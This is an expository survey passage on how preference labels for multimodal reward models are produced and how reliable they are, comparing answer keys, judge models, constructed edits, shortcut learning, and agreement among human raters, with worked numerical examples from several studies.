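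Some image collections come with human-written captions, and a program can score a response by its overlap with them. But a caption is only one of many good descriptions. Suppose the human caption reads "two brown horses beside a red fence". A response that changes "red" to "blue" contains six of the caption's seven words. "A pair of chestnut horses next to a red fence" is accurate but contains only four. Scoring by simple word overlap would rank the wrong response higher. It would also give no credit for a true detail that the caption leaves out.

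CHAIR, a narrower measure from 2018, compares only the objects mentioned in a caption with the objects people have recorded for the photograph. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had a model write 16 captions for each photograph in a sample from COCO, a widely used image collection, and paired captions that passed the CHAIR check with captions that failed. They combined the resulting set of about 1,000 caption pairs with about 2,400 correctness pairs from question-answer datasets.

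The CHAIR labels do not depend on how a caption is phrased, as long as the program recognises the names of the objects. They also come from the model's own errors. But the check covers only object types on COCO's list. It would catch an invented dog in the horse photograph, but not a third horse, because horses are already listed for that image. It would also miss a wrong colour for the fence. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that the captions mention fewer absent COCO objects, not that they are more accurate in general.

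### Asking a judge, with or without the answer

A judge model can assess qualities that none of these checks covers, such as whether a response is useful or harmful. The dataset behind *Silkie* is an early large-scale example. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes its later version, which has about 82,000 instructions covering 67,000 images. For each instruction, the researchers collected responses from at least four models drawn at random from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V then rated every response from 1 to 5 on each of the three criteria described earlier. To save money, the researchers put all three criteria and four responses into one request, which brought the cost to about 0.4 cents per instruction. This process produced 399,000 pairs, almost five per instruction.

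GPT-4V was given the image and the instruction but no reference answer, so the method can use any prompt, including ones that nobody has answered before. However, the label depends on whether GPT-4V interprets the image correctly. In one example, the question was whether the wall had an analog clock with a white frame. One response said yes and gave its location, and the other said there was no such clock. GPT-4V missed the clock and gave the wrong response 5 on all three criteria and the right one 5, 5 and 1. The wrong response therefore became the chosen one, with an average of 5 against 3.67. Both responses got full marks for helpfulness, although they contradicted each other. The human annotators who looked at this pair all preferred the correct response.

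If the judge had known that the recorded answer was "yes", it would have had a reason to look again. Zhang and colleagues built their pipeline for *DT2IT-MRM* around this idea, using GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model, as the judge. The pipeline has five steps:

1. The researchers collect prompts that already have a reference answer. The prompts cover questions about photographs, charts and documents, science and mathematics problems, and requests that test safety.
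2. One model, picked at random from the pool of six, writes several responses to each prompt.
3. GPT-5.2 sees all the responses together, along with the image and the reference answer. It first writes its own answer to the question. It then decides how much weight to give accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language, creativity and ethics, and scores each response from 0 to 10 on all six.
4. If all the responses score well or all score badly, the researchers add a worse or a better one, as described in the previous section. They pick the model that writes the better response at random from several commercial models, so that those responses do not share a style.
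5. GPT-5.2 scores each response again, this time without seeing the others. A pair stays in the dataset only if the same response wins both times.

The overall score is a weighted average. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5, and the red-fence response gets 10 for it while the blue-fence response gets 4, the red-fence response scores 3 points higher overall when the other scores are equal. The weights can change with the question, so creativity can matter for a story about the photograph but hardly at all for a question about the fence. VLFeedback always weights its three criteria equally, so full marks for ethics can offset a serious factual error.

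The order of the responses can affect a judge's scores, and the second round of scoring guards against this known weakness. If one response wins by 0.2 points when the judge scores the two together but loses by 0.2 when it scores them separately, the pair is too uncertain to keep. This rule reduced the dataset from 405,000 to 337,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the smaller set was more accurate. The rule probably also removes some pairs in which one response really is slightly better.

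GPT-5.2 is instructed to examine the image carefully and warned that the reference answer may contain errors, so the reference alone does not determine the label. This helps when the dataset is wrong, but it also allows a judge that misreads the image to reject a correct reference. The main advantage over simple matching is flexibility. A judge can recognize synonyms, so the sources here include GQA, a set of questions about photographs that Wang and colleagues left out of their correctness pairs. A judge can also compare two responses that both reach the right answer but differ in their reasoning. The drawback is that every prompt needs a reference answer, which VLFeedback does not require.

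For prompts with more than one image, Zhang and colleagues reused human labels from a different task, in which other researchers had asked people which of two generated images was better for a text prompt. The pipeline shows a reward model the text and both images, and asks it to compare the images. If people preferred the first image, the chosen response is "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the rejected response is the opposite statement. This added 133,000 pairs of templated responses.

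### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Pairs can be made without a judge by assuming that the better model writes the better response, but Li and colleagues found that this can lower the trained model's benchmark score. They tested the assumption on the VLFeedback data, where GPT-4V had an average rating of 4.70, far ahead of the runner-up's 3.95, although it was rating its own responses. They made a set of pairs in which GPT-4V's response was always the chosen one and used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open multimodal model, on them. Its perception score on MME, a broad benchmark for multimodal models, fell from 1,439 to 1,210. With the judge's labels, it rose to 1,540 instead. The model trained on GPT-4V's responses had learned to write detailed answers and ignored the format that the benchmark required.

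*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong and a weak model only to produce responses that are likely to differ in quality. Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI and Doubao-1.5-Pro from ByteDance, then decide which response is better. Each judge scores both responses from 0 to 10, picks the better one or declares a tie, and explains its choice in terms of fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The method is the same for images, video and audio, except that the judges should look for different evidence, such as whether a response gets the order of events in a video right.

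Kong and colleagues drop a pair if the judges pick different winners or if either declares a tie. If the judges agree, the researchers average the scores and, where the details differ, combine the explanations. Further rules remove near-identical responses, refusals, explanations that contradict the verdict, and pairs in which both responses are poor. The final dataset has about 41,000 pairs, of which 17,000 are for images, 12,200 for video and 11,800 for audio.

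The judges preferred the weaker model's response surprisingly often. The table gives the rates before filtering and the share of pairs the researchers discarded. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Input | Strong model | Weak model | GPT-4o-mini prefers weak | Doubao prefers weak | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7% | 2% | 10% |
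| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11% | 17% | 19% |
| Audio | R1-AQA-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 32% | 28% | 29% |

If the judges are right, labelling the larger Omni model's response as better would mislabel more than a quarter of the audio pairs in the last row. The judges may be less reliable on audio, which would also raise this rate. In the first row, by contrast, the strong model wins so consistently that a reward model could do well by recognising its style, the shortcut described in the previous section.

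Using two judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each is wrong about 20% of pairs, that their errors are unrelated, and that neither declares a tie. They would agree on the right response for 64% of pairs and on the wrong one for 4%. If the pairs they disagree on are discarded, about 6% of the remaining labels would be wrong. If both judges were always wrong about the same pairs, for example because they miss the same faint sounds, they would never disagree and the error rate would stay at 20%. A reference answer could catch some of these shared mistakes. Clotho-AQA, the source of the audio questions, comes with answers, but the judges' prompt includes only the question, the file and the two responses.

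## What makes a preference label reliable, and how do automatic labels go wrong?

A preference label is reliable if it agrees with what a careful comparison of both responses with the image would show. Every labelling method gets some pairs wrong, but the share of wrong labels is only a rough measure of how much they harm training. Whether the errors follow a pattern matters more, because the model learns the pattern as if it were part of the goal. When errors are scattered, the model still learns the right preferences, only more weakly.

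### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that careful raters would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that a labelling method flips a fraction e of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the share is 0.74. Most labels still favor A, so a model trained on enough of them learns the right order, but with a smaller margin. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores falls from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. No preference changes direction as long as e is below one half.

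If random errors flip each label with probability e, they shrink the preference's distance from an even split to 1 − 2e times its original size. The number of labels needed to detect a slight preference therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 times as many labels when e is 0.2 and 25 times as many when it is 0.4. Automatic labels are cheap enough that developers can often afford the smaller increase.

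In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues derive a similar result for constructed labels. In their simplified model, a fraction η of the original captions are correct, each edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse, and the label always favours the original. If training compares each caption only with its own edited copy, the correct version scores higher by log(η/(1 − η)). This gap is 1.39 when 80% of the originals are correct and 0.41 when 60% are. The result is the formula above with p = 1 and e = 1 − η.

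Systematic errors can teach a model the wrong preference even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose 10,000 labels in a set of 100,000 pairs are wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels are correct for every kind of pair, so the model can still learn the right order. But if the judge cannot count, it might mislabel all the pairs that differ in a count and label the rest correctly. The error rate is still 10%, but the model learns to prefer wrong counts, and more labels from the same judge would repeat the mistake.

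An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that more data can make a reward model worse. Their model scored 79.4% across three benchmarks after training on 470,000 pairs. Adding about as many pairs from five public datasets, with their original labels, lowered the score to 75.5%. Three of the datasets had automatic labels (RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and POVID) and two had human ones (MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle, a collection of users' votes). Random errors are an unlikely explanation for such a drop, because the clean half of the data would still train the model toward the right answers. Either the errors followed a pattern or the added labels rewarded something different from what the benchmarks measure. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which comes from the same project as the MM-RLHF dataset. This suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

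### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A correctness label depends only on the final answer, so it can favour a response whose reasoning is wrong. Yasunaga and colleagues saw how often this happens when they built the knowledge and mathematics parts of Multimodal RewardBench from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions in 30 subjects, and MathVista. They dropped the 20% of questions that gave no usable pair, then had subject experts read the reasoning behind the correct answers. They removed 40% of the remaining examples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. Out of every 100 questions, about 80 gave a pair that would have passed a check of the final answer, but only about 48 gave one that also passed the experts' check.

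The 40% applies to difficult questions and to models available in late 2024, so it may not hold for newer models. Many of the removed pairs may also have been ordered correctly, since a flawed argument with the right answer is arguably better than one with the wrong answer. But DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen response relative to the rejected one, including the flawed steps, and a reward model learns to give such steps a high score. Conversely, if a response reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line, all its sound steps are rejected too.

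Lucky guesses are the simplest case. Suppose a model answering a four-option question knows the answer on 40% of its attempts and picks at random on the other 60%. It is right 40% + 60%/4 = 55% of the time, and 15 of those 55 percentage points come from guessing, so about 27% of its correct answers have no valid reasoning behind them. The table shows how this share changes with the model's knowledge and the number of options.

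| Attempts on which the model knows the answer | Lucky share of correct answers, four options | Lucky share of correct answers, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 47% |
| 40% | 27% | 13% |
| 80% | 6% | 2% |

The share of lucky guesses among chosen responses can be much higher. The calculation assumes that the model has the same 40% chance of knowing the answer to every question. Suppose instead that it always knows the answer to 40% of the questions and always guesses on the rest. Luck still accounts for 27% of its correct answers. But the model never gets the questions it knows wrong, so they never yield a pair. Every pair comes from a question on which the model guessed, so every chosen response is a lucky guess. Real models fall between these two cases, so the share is probably above 27%.

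Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions, as the Seed1.5-VL Technical Report did for its reinforcement learning data, makes lucky answers rare. A model can still reach the correct answer through other flawed reasoning, such as making two errors that cancel out or recalling the answer and then justifying it badly.

### Where judges go wrong

A judge can take the reasoning into account, but it may not be able to determine the correct answer itself. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as a judge without reference answers, and it agreed with the benchmark label on 74% of 6,128 pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench, it was right 86% of the time for short questions about images, but only 61% of the time when it had to tell a correct long response from an incorrect one. Some of these misses may be errors in the benchmark, but a judge this inaccurate on long responses would mislabel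 many of them.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that judges favour responses in certain positions, although they do not measure how strong the effect is. The harm depends on how researchers order the responses. Suppose a judge recognises the better response in 70% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the other 30%. If the order is random, half of those picks are right, so 15% of all labels are wrong, and the errors are random. But if a stronger model's response always comes first, that model wins all the undecided pairs, and a model trained on the labels learns to prefer the stronger model's style. Researchers can detect the problem by asking the judge about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because the judge will contradict itself on exactly the pairs it could not decide.

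The order of the responses also matters in testing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original evaluation of R1-Reward, a reward model that writes out its reasoning, always put the chosen response first. A model that always picked the first response would have scored 100%. In their own evaluation, R1-Reward scored 50.8% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as guessing. They also found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, which made many of its verdicts unreadable, so position may not be the only reason for the low score.

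If a rule replaced the judge and always preferred the response from the model with the stronger reputation, all of its errors would favour that model. The nominally weaker model won about 2% to 32% of the comparisons by Kong and colleagues, and the rule would mislabel those wins. Even at 2%, the errors would be systematic, whereas a judge's mistakes depend on the question and some of them cancel out.

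### Shortcuts

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even if every label is right, because it can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training pairs but does not make a response better.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a model's captions, and it scored only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench. Random errors in the labels would have pulled its accuracy towards 50%, but not below it. A score of 36% means that the reward model had learned a consistent pattern that favoured the wrong answer, and reversing all its choices would have given about 64%. The labels may still have been mostly right, since people may well have written the more accurate captions. In a second run, the researchers used the captioning model's captions as the chosen responses and damaged copies of them as the rejected ones. This removed the difference in authorship,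 and the resulting reward model scored 68.9%.

The same researchers found that a length shortcut can persist even when the edits don't change length. In two-thirds of their pairs, the rejected caption was exactly as long as the chosen one. They trained reward models from two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model, and tested them on a category of questions about social bias, such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, where the right answer is "unclear". The reward model based on the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8%, and the one based on the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%.

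Neither score is strong evidence about bias. In eight repeat runs of a simplified version of the training, the averages were 96.7% and 56.9%, so the gap was smaller but not due to chance. The smaller model tended to give longer responses lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger one tended to give them higher scores (+0.44). The bias category also distorts the overall comparison. The smaller model leads 70.8% to 65.9% on all the released pairs, but the larger one leads 65.8% to 60.2% when the bias questions and the short questions about images are excluded.

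This happened because pairs of equally long responses teach a model neither to prefer long responses nor to ignore length. The training also compared captions of different images, and those captions do differ in length. Any length preference the model learned from those comparisons remained.

Balancing the average length of chosen and rejected responses does not stop a model from learning to use length as a cue, as a numerical example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose half the captions describe indoor scenes and half describe outdoor ones. Among the chosen captions, 80% of the indoor ones are short and 80% of the outdoor ones are long. Among the rejected captions, 80% of the indoor ones are long and 80% of the outdoor ones are short. Half of the captions in each group are short, so comparing average lengths would not reveal a problem. But short indoor captions are four times as common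 among the chosen captions as among the rejected ones, and a model can learn this pattern.

**Text without the image.** In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues tested how much reward models need the image. They trained InternVL2-8B as a reward model on each of three datasets, once with the images and once without, and tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table shows the accuracy and how often the chosen response was the longer one.

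| Dataset | Source of the labels | With images | Without images | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | Judge | 87.1% | 85.4% | 59.8% |
| POVID | Constructed | 100.0% | 99.5% | 31.5% |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 87.0% | 85.5% | 67.8% |

Removing the images lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Response length explains part of this, but a rule based on length alone would be right in at most about 60% to 69% of pairs. When the researchers balanced response lengths in the test sets, accuracy without images fell only slightly. RLHF-V has the same problem even though people made its corrections, so shortcuts are not unique to automatic labels.

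High accuracy without the image can be legitimate, because the text alone can show that a response ignores the question or contradicts itself, and a reward model should penalise that. The drop in accuracy on other datasets is stronger evidence of a fault. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% on their own dataset but 68.1% on the other two. The one trained on POVID fell from 100% to as little as 47.8%.

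The researchers split each unfamiliar test set according to whether a reward model trained without images ranked the pair correctly. The reward model trained with images was 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on the pairs it got right. Those pairs may be harder, and the three datasets may also use different standards for a good response. Still, a gap this large suggests that the models trained with images were relying mostly on the text.

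POVID creates its rejected responses by editing good answers to add hallucinations, which often include descriptive details that the question did not ask for. A reward model can reject such a response because of the extra details, whether or not they are true. Zhang and colleagues object to edited responses in general for this reason, and the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* raises the same concern.

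Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) argue in *VAPR* that the problem is careless editing. They give GPT-4o a question, a good answer and instructions for that type of question, and ask it to change only the words that matter. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image." GPT-4o works from the text alone, which they consider more reliable than asking a model to interpret the image. For colours, counts and captions, they also keep a list of recently used substitutes to avoid repeating the same wrong answers.

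The resulting responses stay much closer to the originals than those in other datasets. Turning one response of a pair into the other takes six word changes on average, compared with 30 for POVID and 62 for RLAIF-V. The two responses differ in length by an average of 3 tokens, compared with 16 for POVID and 15 for RLAIF-V. When people checked 500 pairs, 97% met the researchers' criteria for a good edit.

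The difference also shows up in training. With DPO on POVID, the policy soon ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which suggests that the pairs contained an easy cue. With VAPR, it improved more slowly and did not reach that accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, averaged 43.8 across ten benchmarks before preference training, 44.8 after training on POVID and 46.0 after training on VAPR. But the datasets also differ in their questions and range of tasks, so the editing method may not account for the whole difference.

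VAPR may also contain shortcuts. Wadhawan and colleagues report that the rejected response is longer in 79% of pairs, although only by about one token on average. A difference that small may be hard for a model to use, but they did not test how well a model could rank the pairs without the images.

A better test for this kind of shortcut is to edit a caption without making it false. If a reward model still scores the original higher, it has learned to detect editing rather than errors. Li and colleagues tried this with reward models trained mostly on captions with small substitutions. The smaller model scored the original higher 51% of the time, as expected if editing had no effect on its scores. The larger one did so only 29% of the time, so it usually favoured the edited version. A score based on the probability an untrained model assigns to each caption favoured the original 91% of the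 time. Edits therefore leave a detectable trace, but training on small edits does not necessarily teach a reward model to use it.

### What the remedies gained

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies by adding them one at a time and training a new reward model at each stage. They began with labels from a judge that scored all the responses to a prompt together. They then added better or worse responses to prompts whose responses were too similar in quality. Finally, they had the judge score each response separately and kept only the pairs in which the same response won under both scoring methods.

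| Labelling method | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | 355,000 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| With added responses | 405,000 | 75.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 76.9% |
| With separate scoring as well | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |

Separate scoring accounts for 1.8 of the 2.6 points gained, even though it removed 68,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reduced position bias. That is plausible, but the filter removes any pair on which the judge is inconsistent, whatever the reason. The 0.8 points from the added responses could come from a better mix of easy and hard pairs or from having 50,000 more pairs.

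Zhang and colleagues and Yasunaga and colleagues both take the two responses in each pair from one model to limit differences in style, but neither group measures how much this helps. The closest evidence is the rise from 36% to 68.9% when Li and colleagues stopped pairing human captions with a model's. Two multimodal models probably write more like each other than like a person, so using only one of them is likely to help less than that change did.

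**Agreement between two judges.** Kong and colleagues used two judges and discarded a pair if either declared a tie or if they picked opposite winners. For image responses from two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o-mini declared ties much more often than Doubao-1.5-Pro (11.5% of pairs versus 2.4%). The filter removed 16.6% of these pairs in total, so the judges picked opposite winners in at most about 5%. Most of the discarded pairs were therefore ones that at least one judge had called a tie.

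Four annotators then checked 300 of the remaining pairs, and their majority verdict matched 83% of the labels. In the previous section's example, where two judges each got 20% of pairs wrong independently, only about 6% of the remaining labels were wrong. The 17% disagreement rate therefore suggests that the judges share some of their errors. It probably overstates the label error rate, though, because about half of the sampled pairs had close scores, compared with 28% of the whole dataset, and a human verdict of "equal" counted as a disagreement. Kong and colleagues did not train a reward model without the filter, so the filter's effect on training is unknown.

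**Less weight for pairs with a shortcut.** Li and colleagues leave the labels alone and change how much each pair counts. They train a second reward model alongside the main one, using the same pairs without the images. The weight of each pair is

weight = text-only loss / (main loss + text-only loss).

If the text-only model ranks a pair easily, with a loss of 0.1, and the main model has a loss of 0.4, the weight is 0.2. If the text-only loss is 1.5 and the main loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.75. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the image helps. The researchers discard the text-only model after training, so the final reward model takes no more compute to run.

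Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset's own test pairs fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method also helped when the reward model chose the best of 64 responses. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Selection by an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

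**Varied difficulty.** Qiu and colleagues argue that DPO concentrates too much on easy pairs. When they sorted held-out pairs by estimated difficulty, the gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses grew much faster for the easy ones. Their method, DA-DPO, estimates difficulty with two existing models. CLIP measures how well each response matches the image, and a multimodal model gives the probability of each response. If both strongly favour the chosen response, the pair is easy.

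DA-DPO then multiplies the difference in reward by a number between 1 and 2 that is larger for easy pairs. The loss for an easy pair therefore levels off sooner, and training stops pushing the two responses apart. Qiu and colleagues report fewer hallucinations and less damage to general abilities than with ordinary DPO.

The difficulty of the pairs made almost no difference to benchmark scores in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They changed one word, three words or every suitable word (13.6 on average) in each rejected caption. Changing more words made the pairs much easier, and accuracy on similar held-out pairs rose from 82% to 99.6%, but scores on Multimodal RewardBench and VL-RewardBench varied by less than one point. The two results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues trained only 2,048 weights on top of a frozen model, while Qiu and colleagues trained the policy itself,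 which has far more room to overfit.

**Correcting existing labels.** After their score fell to 75.5%, Zhang and colleagues cleaned the five public datasets. They had several reward models vote on every pair and, among the labels that the vote contradicted, reversed the half with the strongest opposition. They then kept the pairs on which their own reward model agreed with the label. They used a group of multimodal models to judge the remaining pairs again, in both orders, and dropped any ties.

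Training on the cleaned data raised the score from 75.5% to 80.5%. The final dataset had only 13,000 fewer pairs than the uncleaned one, out of 942,000, so most of the improvement probably came from correcting labels rather than deleting pairs. However, 80.5% is only 1.1 points above the score without any of the public data. The procedure also cannot detect errors that the reward models share, because it keeps every label on which they agree.

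**Checks on the reasoning.** Yasunaga and colleagues had experts read the reasoning in order to build a test set, so their work shows how common faulty reasoning is but not how much a model would gain from training on checked responses. Kong and colleagues provide the closest measurement of that gain. Their judges comment on the reasoning when they explain a verdict, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model that learned to write these explanations averaged 71.8% across four benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for a version that learned only the verdicts. This shows that explanations add useful information to labels. But nobody verified the individual steps of the responses, and annotators who reviewed the 300 sampled pairs accepted only 79% of the explanations.

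## How reliable are human raters, and what do they notice that an answer key does not?

Researchers often test automatic labels against human judgment. In Kong and colleagues' test, four annotators accepted 83% of the labels on which two judge models had agreed. Such a test assumes that the annotators are right, but two people who compare the same responses often disagree, because one has missed something or because they want different things from an answer. How often they disagree depends on who the raters are, what the researchers ask them to judge, and how the researchers handle pairs on which raters disagree.

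### Three ways of collecting human labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, built a dataset of more than 120,000 human comparisons when most human-labelled multimodal datasets had fewer than 10,000 examples. (This is not the group behind *DT2IT-MRM*.) They started with 10 million questions and instructions and grouped the images by similarity to choose a varied set of about 30,000. Of these, 4,235 were about videos and 1,999 tested safety. Four large models generated the responses for images, and three generated those for videos.

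More than 50 annotators worked on the responses for two months. They scored each response on five-step scales for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, and noted their reasons. They then ranked all the responses to each question. A ranking of four responses without ties gives six pairs, which is how 30,000 questions could produce so many comparisons. Eight experts checked the work periodically, and annotators redid low-quality samples.

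If all the responses were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct answer to serve as the chosen response. If they were equally good, the annotator made a worse version by adding a deliberate error. The labels on these pairs are constructed, even though a person made them, and a reward model could learn to recognise the editing.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues used human annotators because they found that models were poor at comparing closely matched responses. In one example, a geometry problem asks for the length of a side but doesn't give enough information to calculate it. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, ranked one of their wrong answers highest. The human annotator noted that the problem could not be solved. The researchers picked such cases to argue for human annotation, so the examples don't show how often a judge fails, and judges have improved since GPT-4o.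 An answer key would not help here either, because if a dataset records an answer to an unanswerable question, a matching program favours whichever response happens to guess it.

For Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues needed fewer labels but had to be more certain of them, because errors in a test set distort every score. Three annotators judged each pair in the general part of the benchmark, marking whether each response was correct and which was better, or whether the two were about equal. The researchers dropped a pair if the annotators gave three different answers about which was better, or if a majority saw no difference. The remaining pairs test whether a reward model recognises correctness if a majority found only one response correct, and test preference if a majority found both correct or both incorrect. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the annotators, including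 specialists for mathematics and for each of 30 academic subjects, at $250 an hour.

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built Omni-RewardBench, a test set of 3,725 labelled comparisons across nine tasks, including questions about images, videos and sounds. For each pair of responses, an annotator wrote one or more criteria in full sentences. Three annotators then independently decided which response was better under each criterion, or called them equal. For two descriptions of a gardening video, one criterion was a coherent account of events from start to finish. Under that criterion, annotators chose the description that follows a woman as she fertilises her roses. The rejected description lists more of the products on screen and might have won under a criterion about completeness.

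The three annotators were PhD students who co-wrote the paper. They discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they could not agree on the label. They therefore failed to agree on almost one in five of the samples that had a usable criterion.

### How often do raters agree?

The simplest measure of reliability is how often two raters give the same label to the same pair of responses. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, cite earlier agreement rates of 63% for a text dataset about helpful and harmless responses, 73% to 77% for summaries, and 60% for generated music. Two raters who picked at random would agree half the time.

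In 75% of cases in Multimodal RewardBench, all three raters agreed on whether a response was correct. Because this was a yes-or-no question, two of the three raters still agreed in the remaining 25%, which is one of three possible pairs. Two raters therefore agreed about 83% of the time (75% + 25%/3). This is higher than any of the text figures, but judging whether a response contains a major error is a narrower task than judging which of two responses is better.

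Unanimity was only 61% in the pilot studies, which corresponds to about 74% agreement between two raters. It rose after Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. Part of the early disagreement came from how annotators understood the task, since some had been objecting to points that the image could not settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

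When raters compared two responses, the rate of "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. This probably means that no rater picked one response while another picked the other. Three raters choosing at random among "first", "second" and "equal" would meet that standard 56% of the time, so 75% is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

Krippendorff's alpha, a common alternative, corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from random labelling, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Jin and colleagues report an alpha of 0.701, so their raters disagreed about 30% as much as chance would predict. The figure pools all nine tasks, so it doesn't show whether people agree less about video or audio than about images. It also overstates the raters' consistency if it leaves out the samples they could not agree on.

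A narrow criterion seems to help raters agree about images too. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six raters judged only which of two images better matched a text prompt, and most pairs of raters reached moderate to substantial agreement.

The most detailed measurement of rater reliability is Broukhim and colleagues' study of speech. They took 100 exchanges between people and chatbots, each with two possible replies, and converted the replies to audio. Participants either read or listened to replies and rated each one from 1 to 100. The researchers kept data from 94 participants, which gave about nine ratings per reply in each format.

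Its measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The table applies this formula to the study's figures for a single rater.

| Raters per reply | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
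| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

By a common convention, reliability of at least 0.5 is moderate and at least 0.75 is good. One rater falls well short of both thresholds, three or four reach moderate reliability, and about nine are needed for good reliability. People were about as consistent when listening as when reading, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, the study covers spoken replies, and its results may not hold for ratings of written answers to questions about a recording.

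Listeners and readers were similarly reliable, but their favourite replies matched for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of these disagreements must be noise, since the two groups agreed more often when one reply was clearly ahead. But hearing the replies instead of reading them also changed how strongly people preferred one, in different directions for different prompts. A developer who converts a text preference dataset to speech and keeps the old labels may therefore train on the wrong preferences.

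### What majority votes and dropped ties hide

Majority voting makes labels more consistent even if no rater becomes more careful. If each rater independently picks the better response 75.5% of the time, two raters agree on 63% of response pairs, which is the agreement rate for helpful and harmless responses. A majority of three such raters is right 85% of the time, and a majority of five is right 90% of the time. Two separate panels of three would agree on 74% of pairs. As with pairs of judge models, the gain disappears if the raters all make the same mistake, such as overlooking a small object.

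The same 63% agreement rate could arise without any mistakes, if 75.5% of people really prefer A and the rest prefer B. A larger panel would then choose A as the label more reliably, but the dataset would no longer record that about a quarter of people disagree. This affects training because the Bradley–Terry model fits a modest gap between the scores only if the labels record the disagreement.

Dropping ties and disputed pairs also raises agreement, because the remaining pairs are clearer. If two raters agree on 90% of 60 clear pairs and on half of 40 close ones, their agreement is 74% overall and 90% once the close pairs are removed. Dropping close pairs makes sense for a test set, where a label that nobody can defend is useless. But a reward model that chooses among several responses from one policy will often face close pairs, and a high score on clear pairs does little to predict how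 well it will judge them.

Broukhim and colleagues sorted prompts by how far apart an AI model had rated the two replies. Where the gap was widest, a single human rating picked the same winner as the full panel 76% to 78% of the time. Where it was narrowest, they agreed 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. A dataset with one rater per pair contains both kinds of label, with no way to tell them apart from the label alone.

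A label also leaves out how strong the preference was. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, estimate this from how quickly a person answered or how many raters agreed, since fast or unanimous choices tend to reflect strong preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one annotator. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. Datasets that keep only the majority label don't include response times or levels of agreement.

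### Mistakes and differences of taste

Two raters may disagree because one has made a mistake, such as about whether a fence in an image is red, or because one prefers a short answer and the other a detailed one, in which case both can be right. Agreement rates count both kinds of disagreement the same way, even though more careful rating would fix only the mistakes.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that much disagreement about text is systematic, because raters differ over values, what the instructions mean, and how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Their reward model produces a range of possible scores for a response instead of a single one, and these scores tend to split into separate clusters as human disagreement grows.

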